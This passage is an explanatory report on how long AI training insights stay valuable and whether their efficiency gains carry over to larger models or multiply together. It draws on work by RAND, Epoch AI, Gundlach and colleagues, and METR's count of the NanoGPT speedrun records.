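# How long AI training insights last, and whether their gains compound across model generations

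## What are algorithmic insights, and what would it mean for them to last?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train new models every few months. Each one depends on computing power (compute), data, and technical knowledge about how to use both to make a capable model. Developers gain this knowledge through experiments. It covers the design of the network, the rules for adjusting it during training, the choice of text, and the software that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together. The models themselves go out of date quickly. If the knowledge behind them lasts much longer, early discoveries keep helping a developer, or a rival that steals them, for years. If the knowledge goes out of date as quickly as the models, a rival gains less by stealing it and the developer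 has less reason to protect it.

### How a language model is made

Developers start with an architecture, the plan that fixes which calculations the model performs and in what order. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 design. Its central operation, attention, lets the model give more or less importance to each earlier word when it predicts the next one. The architecture includes a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. These start as random numbers, so at first the model produces gibberish.

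Developers then collect text from the web and elsewhere, remove duplicates and junk, and choose the data mixture, meaning the share of the training text that comes from each source.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next piece. The size of the error is called the loss. The software calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and an optimizer, a rule for turning those directions into changes, adjusts all the weights slightly. Repeating this cycle over trillions of pieces of text, for weeks or months, produces a base model. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the base model's loss measures how well it compresses the information in text, and that this helps researchers forecast how strong a model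 will be after pre-training.

A base model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and finish tasks. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training shifts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, none of which the pre-training loss captures. For deployment, engineers load the finished weights onto servers and connect them to a chat window, search tools and other software. Running the finished model is called inference.

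Training produces weights, which are a file of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights and the architecture can run the model immediately, though better models may eventually make it unattractive. The weights fit the architecture they were trained with, and they contain no instructions for building a successor.

### What RAND counts as an insight

Those instructions are closer to what the research organisation RAND calls "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) uses the term for techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The report sorts insights by the stage at which they apply.

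- **Pre-training.** The transformer is the standard example. It replaced designs that read text strictly in sequence, and it made much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward. Techniques of this kind can change a model's abilities a great deal without the cost of training it again from scratch.
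- **Inference.** In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is quicker than having the large model write every word itself.

Some techniques fit more than one category. RAND's report puts mixture-of-experts routing (each word passes through only part of the network) under inference in the main text, but lists it among pre-training architectures in the appendix. This overlap hardly matters for security planning, but it matters somewhat more for durability, because a technique that saves money at two stages can lose its value at one and keep it at the other.

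The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and compute. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation (the procedure for working out which way each weight should move), unless a developer has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. But the examples in the appendix, from the transformer to RLHF, come from published papers, because nobody outside a company can catalogue what it still hides. It is clearer to use "algorithmic insight" for both published and unpublished techniques, and "secret" only for an insight not yet known outside the developer that holds it. One limitation is that nearly all the evidence on how insights age comes from ones that are no longer secret or never were.

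### Transferability and shelf life

Most of the properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list concern how hard an insight is to guard: its size, how many employees need it, where it is kept, and how much an outsider can infer from the product. Two others concern its value to someone who obtains it. Transferability is how easily the insight can be applied to other model families, chips, tasks or kinds of data. Shelf life is how long the insight stays "differentially valuable", meaning that it puts its holder ahead of those who lack it.

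An insight's shelf life can end when something better supersedes it or when another party discovers it independently. A leak has the same effect as a rediscovery, only sooner. A superseded technique is of little use to anyone, including anyone who steals it. But a rediscovered technique works as well as it did before, so the first developer should keep using it even though it no longer provides a lead.

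RAND judges that algorithmic insights last anywhere from weeks to years. It consulted 20 experts about what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences would help, but did not track how long particular techniques stayed useful or exclusive.

### Three questions that often run together

In an example from RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that if an adversary had obtained the core of RLHF before its publication, the resulting advantage would have "compounded across every subsequent model generation". (A model generation is a new model trained to replace the previous one, usually with more compute or a changed training recipe.) That phrase combines at least three separate claims, which are easy to confuse.

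In one sense, an insight lasts if it still works on the next model, which this report calls carry-over. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives two contrasting examples. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep training stable, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parallel attention units share stored results, did very little for small models but became important as models grew. An insight can therefore keep working, stop working or become more useful on later models.

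Another claim is that an insight's gain compounds with the gains from other insights. Suppose two techniques each cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.5. If their effects are independent, using both cuts it by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If both fix the same training instability, the second may add almost nothing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several well-known changes together and got less than the product of their separate gains. "Compounding" can also mean, more loosely, that an insight speeds up later research. For example, a better way of predicting the results of large training runs from small ones makes no model more efficient by itself, but it helps researchers find the next improvement sooner.

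The remaining claim is exclusivity, meaning that rivals do not yet have the insight. RLHF does not fit this part of the phrase. The method grew out of a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, as Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* recounts, and the collaborators published it, so any developer could then use it. RLHF had excellent carry-over, improving new models for years, but a thief's head start would have ended when the paper came out. An insight can also stay exclusive without carrying over. A trick for getting more speed out of one generation of chips might never leak and still be worthless once the developer replaces the chips.

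A long record of use is therefore good evidence of carry-over and no evidence at all of a lasting lead.

### How researchers measure a gain

Insights do such different things that comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an insight brings a 1.5× gain, a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations now achieves what used to take 1.5 × 10²⁵. For scale, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to company statements discussed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

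Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in steps:

1. Train a model with compute C in the old way and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C plus the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old way would need to reach that higher performance.
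4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

In practice they had no budget for experiments and worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20-fold, by an unknown margin.

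Effective compute is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain from an insight. Epoch AI describes the effect as having a larger compute budget. With the 1.5× insight, a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train a model as good as one that would otherwise have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, or use about 6.7 × 10²⁴ to match the quality that 10²⁵ operations gave before. Most insights allow both. Epoch AI points out that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an exception. It reproduces an existing level of ability with very little compute, but a developer cannot use it to push the largest model beyond its own level.

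Another weakness of the unit is that the size of a gain depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the post-training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that used RLHF, produced a gain of more than 3,900× on following instructions, more than 130× on some other language tests, and none on many others. If developers stop caring about the task on which a gain was measured, the gain stops mattering, even though the technique still works as well as before.

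The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example above, f(1.5 × 10²⁵) = 1.5. If f has the same value at every C, the gain is scale-invariant, and a developer can use a test on a small model to predict the gain on a large one. If f rises or falls with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a single figure such as "1.5×" holds only at the compute where it was measured.

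A count of operations also leaves out some of what engineers contribute. Chips rarely run at their theoretical top speed, and keeping them busy gets harder as they get faster and developers link more of them together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company might work hard all year just to keep its utilisation steady. From outside, this would look like zero algorithmic progress alongside fast growth in compute.

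Growth in effective compute is often quoted as a rate for a whole field. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute in image recognition about every nine months. Such a rate does not measure how long any single insight lasted. It could be the same whether old techniques stayed in use while new ones added to them, or each year's techniques replaced the last year's.

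### Method, settings, code and experience

A single insight usually has several parts. In a fictional scenario that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to illustrate security levels, a company's training recipe consists of specific techniques, their configurations, and the internal analysis that produced both. They also note that a recipe can exist at once as code, as documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. It helps to separate four things when asking how insights age.

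The method is the idea itself, such as "take large steps early in training and smaller ones later", and it may fit in a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even something as important as transformer attention could leak through an overheard phone call.

The settings are the numbers that make the method work on a particular model, such as how large the first steps should be (the learning rate). They can become outdated even when the method still works. A developer who copied one model's learning rate to a model of another size could easily conclude that a good method had failed. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each family of models they compared, and fitted a curve relating the rate to model size. Their transformers had only about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The curve stays useful longer than any single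 rate on it, and is arguably a small method in its own right.

Code ties the method to particular chips, networks and software libraries. It can need rewriting when the hardware changes, with the idea underneath untouched.

Experience is harder to define. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which studies how to reproduce published research automatically, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that nobody can determine from a paper alone. Researchers can work out some of these from the code of related papers, and others only by running the program and watching its logs, or by comparing many people's implementations. Experience also includes research judgement, which is even harder to pin down. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, told Air Street Press that "knowing what an experiment tells you and what it doesn't tell you is important". Because this skill isn't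 tied to a particular model, it could well outlast every technique the team now uses, but the team can lose it when a researcher leaves.

Exclusivity probably also ends at different times for different parts of the bundle. A rival who hears the method described has the idea immediately, but may still need months to find the settings by experiment, write the code and learn which warning signs in the logs are serious.

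## Do efficiency gains hold as models are trained with more compute?

Developers usually train each new model with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, an insight found today has to work on a model trained with roughly 17 times as much compute in two years. Most published measurements estimate how fast the field as a whole improves, rather than following single insights across such a jump, and they are easy to overinterpret.

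### How fast training methods have improved

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they used test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of nearly threefold a year, which adds up to a gain of about 22,000× over 2014 to 2023.

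Their method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights, N, and the amount of text it trains on, D:

L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text. The constants a, b, α and β are fitted to data. Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D by a factor that grows with the calendar year, so a 2020 model counts as if it had more weights and more text than a 2015 model of the same actual size. The fitted growth of that factor is the rate of progress. This approach wrongly treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods.

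*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that estimates of progress can be far off when developers' choices of compute and text depend on the quality of their methods. Developers know from their own experiments how good their methods are, and they use that knowledge to decide how much compute and text to use. Suppose those with the best methods also use the most text. Some of the gains from better methods are then attributed to the text, and progress looks slower than it was. If developers with better methods use less text instead, progress looks faster than it was. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

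Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the error. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement that extra text cannot explain, divided by β. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 when estimated from Ho and colleagues' data. If the experimental value is right, the estimate overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and the halving time would be closer to six years than to eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

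A six-year halving time does look too long. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 about seven years later. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for about sixfold of this 600-fold fall in cost, which leaves 100-fold for everything else, or a halving about every 13 months. A six-year halving time would have reduced the cost little more than twofold over the same period. But Byrnes also guesses that better training text made the largest contribution, about 8×, so the comparison doesn't show how much came from architecture or optimizers.

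In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but raised the best guess to about 10× a year, with much wider error bars (an 80% interval from 2× to 50×). Part of the rise comes from counting post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out.

The published estimates that Ho surveyed have error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× a year. A common method is to pick a level of ability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, but this can give badly wrong estimates when only a few models reach that level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that implies progress of 5¹², or roughly 240 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a common scale, also produced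 a very wide range. It had too little data on starting models of different sizes to check whether the gains depended on scale.

### What a fast rate leaves open

Like the estimate for image recognition, these rates would look the same whether developers kept their old techniques or replaced them every year. If a technique's gains grow with scale, the rates could also come from that technique alone. Suppose the compute needed for some result halves every year for three years, an eightfold gain. A developer could have made one change at the start and then trained larger models, on which that change saved a larger and larger share of the compute. The insight behind the change would then become more useful every year, but only to a developer that keeps buying compute.

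Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that particular settings and tokenizers (the rules for cutting text into pieces) might lose their effect on larger models, and that recent innovations might do little for small ones. They also noted that they did not directly observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data.

### Small experiments and a long extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the missing gains. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained two versions of the transformer, one with modern components and one, called "Retro", that undid four later refinements, including changes to how it encodes word positions and to its layer normalization. The LSTMs had about 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights, and the transformers covered a similar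 range.

For each design they subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as compute increases. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes about 19% of the transformer's removable loss but only about 14% of the LSTM's. This difference compounds with every tenfold increase. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the better level of 2.5.

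The Retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. So the refinements made after 2017 brought modest gains that stayed about the same size as models grew, at least over this range. This is respectable carry-over, since a technique that gives a 1.2× gain on a small model and the same gain on a larger one has lost none of its value.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale they assign to notable models in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM was 3,360×. Switching to an early transformer contributed 352×, and correcting how developers chose model size contributed another 3.7×. Everything else contributed about 2.6×, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs, whose 2× gain they took from other papers. The two largest changes multiply to about 1,300×. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them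 on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total.

The 3,360× figure is an extrapolation from experiments that stop four to five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which it applies, and small errors in a slope become large ones over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs.

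Epoch AI's February article quotes an earlier version of this work, which gave gains of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶, and a total above 20,000× at 10²³. The later version's total is lower partly because it is for a smaller training run. The implied yearly rate fell only slightly, from 2.23× to about 2.1×.

Even the revised total falls short of the 2024 estimate of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or slight errors in their exponents could account for the difference. They ran no experiments on data or post-training.

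### A rule that went wrong only at larger scale

The 3.7× correction shows how an insight can expire without anyone noticing. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this choice. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of text. In 2022 a DeepMind team repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up, and found that the two should grow at the same rate. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the text.

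Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule as formulas, which nearly agree for small training runs but diverge as compute grows. At 10¹⁹ operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 270 million weights and the Chinchilla rule one of about 230 million. At 10²³ operations, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion weights and the Chinchilla rule about 15 billion. By their formula, the compute saved by using the Chinchilla rule also grows, from almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7× at 10²³. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the saving at 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time. Both calculations assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

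Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's test models, to leaving out the weights that turn pieces of text into numbers, and to using the same warm-up period (the initial period when the learning rate rises) for every run. These choices did little harm at the team's scale. Byrnes suggests the correction took two years partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required paying for many large runs.

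Kaplan's fitted curve became inaccurate for models much larger than the ones it was based on. Researchers found the mistake by fitting curves again, and the method remained in use. A developer relying on Kaplan's numbers, which were public in 2020, would have trained small models well but wasted more money as its models grew.

### One old insight, counted every year

If a gain grows with compute, one old insight can look like a steady stream of new ones in the statistics. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except to train larger models. If the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times at 2025 scale, the 2024 method would record an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since the switch.

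Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a real sequence of designs, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers is much use to a developer deciding what to do next, since developers no longer plan to train large LSTMs.

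Holding compute fixed removes much of the repeated counting. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, does this with the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but about every 13 months if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the one-off arrival of the transformer, and without it the doubling time is far longer.

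The repeated counting is a flaw in the statistics, but it is also strong evidence that gains carry over to later models. A developer that adopted the transformer in 2018 has probably gained more from it with each new model, even if calling the later gains "progress" is misleading.

### Evidence from larger models

By late 2026 there was some evidence that the same pattern appears at larger scale, which would make doubts about the small experiments matter less. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested model growth, a technique in which the network becomes deeper partway through training. The rationale is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so they don't need the extra depth until later. The paper fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture, with settings chosen separately for each.

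Growing the model brought a gain of 1.55× over a standard transformer at 10²⁰ operations. Chen and colleagues then trained a model of 7.4 billion weights with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, eight times the largest run used in the fit. Its loss matched the prediction, and the gain rose to 1.8×. They expect a gain of 2.7× at 10²⁵ operations, but nobody has tested the almost four orders of magnitude in between. Nobody has checked Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation with a larger run.

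The same model matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of standard tests with about 20 times less compute. The measured gain again depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The 20× figure includes years of other people's improvements, while the 1.8× is closer to what a developer would gain by adding model growth to a current recipe.

Most techniques probably don't give larger gains as compute grows. Chen and colleagues note that improvements by a constant factor are more common than improvements to the exponent. Mixture-of-experts may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. The two studies differ widely on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰.

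Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Ho and colleagues point out that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, so a researcher who tested only tiny models might have rejected transformers. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering the training text may be another example, since Forethought cites a study in which the benefit faded and then reversed as compute grew.

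Failures of this kind are hard to count because developers seldom report dropping a technique after a disappointing large run. Published insights therefore probably make gains seem to carry over to larger runs better than they do.

### When compute limits what an insight is worth

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn scale dependence into a very simple model. Economists usually write AI capability as C = A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. (C stands for capability here, not compute.) Under this formula, an algorithm ten times better gives ten times the capability whatever the budget. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

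C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In arbitrary units, the two formulas give the following results.

| Training compute, T | Algorithm quality, A | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
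| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A developer with T = 10 gains nothing by raising A from 100 to 1,000, because compute already limited its capability. A developer with T = 1,000 gains tenfold from the same improvement, but its capability then reaches the limit of T², or 1,000,000, and cannot rise further until it obtains more compute.

No real insight produces gains this abruptly. In the LSTM experiments, the gain grows gradually, and the refinements to the transformer after 2017 look much more like the ordinary formula. Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that C = A · T is the wrong description of past progress, which seems too strong for experiments on models this small. But the extreme version is useful for thinking about durability, because it describes an insight that is worthless when found and valuable years later. In that version,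 two developers with the same secret can also gain very different amounts from it, and one who stole it but had T = 10 would get no immediate benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own model. Insights may have favoured large training runs because researchers had large runs to work on. Researchers have little reason to look for a method that helps only at a scale they can't reach, and they couldn't confirm that it worked. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. The historical pattern would then partly reflect which methods researchers looked for, and would be a poor guide to what a developer short of compute could discover.

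Growing compute also makes some insights easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a clumsy version tried in 2026 would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. If that is right, the insights that gain most from scale are also the ones a rival with enough compute is most likely to discover without theft.

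## Do gains from different insights multiply?

The recipe for a leading model combines many insights, most of them small. If their gains multiply, ten techniques that each give 1.2× would together give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2×. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such gains "compute multipliers". He writes that every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally finds one of about 10×.

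Gains can also compound by speeding up later research, but evidence for one kind of compounding isn't evidence for the other. For example, the gains from ten techniques could multiply perfectly without making an eleventh technique any easier to find.

### Measuring techniques separately and together

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains multiply, using a transformer with 3.6 million weights. They reverted one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Normalizing the numbers before each attention step instead of after gave a gain of 1.87×. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and a newer version of the simple function inside each layer gave 1.17×. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

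The combined test used the Retro transformer, which lacks four refinements found in the modern transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a difference of 3.55× between the two, but the measured difference was 1.33×. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the prediction was 21.7× and the measurement 7.9×. The switch from the LSTM to the Retro transformer contributes about 6× to both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four refinements.

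The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many training runs, whereas the gains from each refinement alone come from individual runs. When Gundlach and colleagues also used individual runs for the combined test, the four refinements gave 2.7×. This is arguably the fairer comparison with the 3.55× product, which is still too high.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the result to putting an old engine in a modern car. A Model T engine might perform far worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. Undoing a single refinement in a modern transformer could likewise hurt performance because the other components don't suit the older design.

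This differs from overlap, in which two techniques remove the same waste. The two problems distort measurements in opposite ways, as invented figures for a model's efficiency show.

| Relation between the two techniques | Neither | One only | Both | Product of gains if each is added alone | Product of gains if each is removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
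| They depend on each other | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 2.78 |

In both rows the true combined gain is 1.5×. When techniques overlap, adding each one to the old model separately and multiplying the gains overstates the total. When techniques depend on each other, the product is too high if researchers start from the new model and remove one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues removed components, so their result points to dependence more than overlap. If that is right, a rival who copied one of these refinements into an older model might gain less than its measured value, or even make the model worse. The developer that holds the technique runs the same risk when it changes the parts around it. Adam illustrates how much those parts matter, since it is now the standard optimizer for transformers but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

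Gains overlap most plainly when one technique replaces another. Suppose one optimizer is 1.4 times as efficient as the original method and a newer one is 1.6 times as efficient as the original. A developer that switches from the first optimizer to the second gains a factor of 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14×. Multiplying the two published gains would give 2.24×, which no model achieves because the new optimizer replaces the old one. A list of past gains therefore overstates the current recipe's total gain if it includes techniques the developer has since dropped.

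Even gains from quite separate parts of training, such as the architecture and the text, may not fully multiply. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports on small models trained on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text gave a gain of 12.0× and newer recipes gave 3.7×, which multiply to about 44×, but the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The paper nevertheless calls the two effects mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That figure is an average over 49 combinations, each trained once, and it can easily hide a large shortfall in the combination that matters most, the newest recipe with the newest text.

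### Seventy-seven small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun measures gains without this problem. It is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text, and it can use only about 124 million weights for each piece of text. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

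These gains multiply because competitors measure each one on top of all the earlier ones. An average improvement of about 4.6% per record is enough to reach 31×. But the size of each gain depends on the order in which techniques are added. A technique looks weaker than it would have at the start if earlier entries have already removed most of the waste it addresses.

METR also used Anthropic's Claude to help classify where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from earlier research or existing software account for 6.7× of the speedup, adaptations of earlier work for 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6×. The inventions include Muon, an optimizer that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

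The 31× gain in 22 months exaggerates the pace of discovery, because so many of the ideas were old. The starting code reproduced GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the first competitors mostly brought it up to date. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6× a year, with the loss, model size and text held fixed. Nearly all of this came from needing fewer operations, while faster software contributed only about 1.1×, probably because the starting code already ran efficiently.

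The same techniques saved almost as much on a model with 1.5 billion weights as on one with 124 million. This is good evidence that a whole set of techniques can carry over to a model 12 times larger, but both models are tiny by current standards. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect some of the tricks to scale. These may be adjustments that suit one size of model, such as a particular change to the learning rate, rather than techniques whose benefit shrinks steadily as models grow.

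The speedrun may also overstate the gains. Its average rate implies a gain of 6.77× for 2019 to 2023, while the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict only 2.85×. Gundlach suspects both that competitors have tuned their entries to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

Much of the fall in cost from GPT-2 to nanochat came from things other than algorithms. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, credits better chips, software, algorithms and text, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes attributes 6× to cheaper hardware and 8× to better training text, and roughly guesses 5× for better learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimizers, and 2.5× for systems work that makes the code run faster on the chips.

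These figures multiply to exactly 600 only because Byrnes chose them to fit that total, so they aren't evidence of whether the gains multiply in practice. Even the hardware figure is uncertain. Gundlach estimates that the cost of computation fell by about 10× between 2019 and 2024, which would leave 60× for everything else instead of 100×.

Gains from better text are also hard to separate from gains from better algorithms. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same fairly small collection of text many times over, and Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from better text comes from using text better. A developer in 2019 who had known to gather more text and repeat it less could have used much less compute without finding better-written text. That knowledge is an algorithmic insight, although it would appear under "data" in a breakdown like this one.

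### Compute multipliers and double counting

Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by about 4× a year. Byrnes objects that seven years at this rate would cut the cost by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, far more than the known improvements to transformers could explain. Byrnes suspects Amodei counts some gains twice, once as better algorithms and again as more compute.

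In one of Byrnes's examples, a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them reduces this to 40%, until its engineers find a way to restore 60%. If the company tripled its number of chips, its useful compute has also tripled. One can credit this to the chips alone, or credit 2× to the chips and 1.5× to the engineers. Crediting 3× to the chips and another 1.5× to the engineers would wrongly give 4.5×. The other example is a new chip that can do less precise arithmetic at lower cost. If engineers adapt the training method to use it and costs fall by 1.3×, that gain could easily be counted under both hardware and algorithms.

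Byrnes may be attacking a stronger claim than the one Amodei made. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, adds that it leaves out efficiency and hardware, and then guesses 4× for "today". So the 4× could be a recent rate that includes better chips. Seven years at 1.68× would give only about 38×. Byrnes considers that the rate may have risen, but thinks Amodei must still believe in a total of at least 3,000×. With hardware included, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by about 2.5× a year. That is slower than 4×, but GPT-2 is a small model, and some techniques save more at larger scale.

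Double counting matters a lot for forecasting the whole field's progress, but much less for valuing a secret. In the example, a rival with the same chips but without the engineers' fix would still run them at 40% of their top speed, so the fix is worth 1.5× to its holder whichever column it goes in. But a developer can't keep multiplying such fixes indefinitely, because no chip can run faster than its top speed.

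### Changes found on a small model

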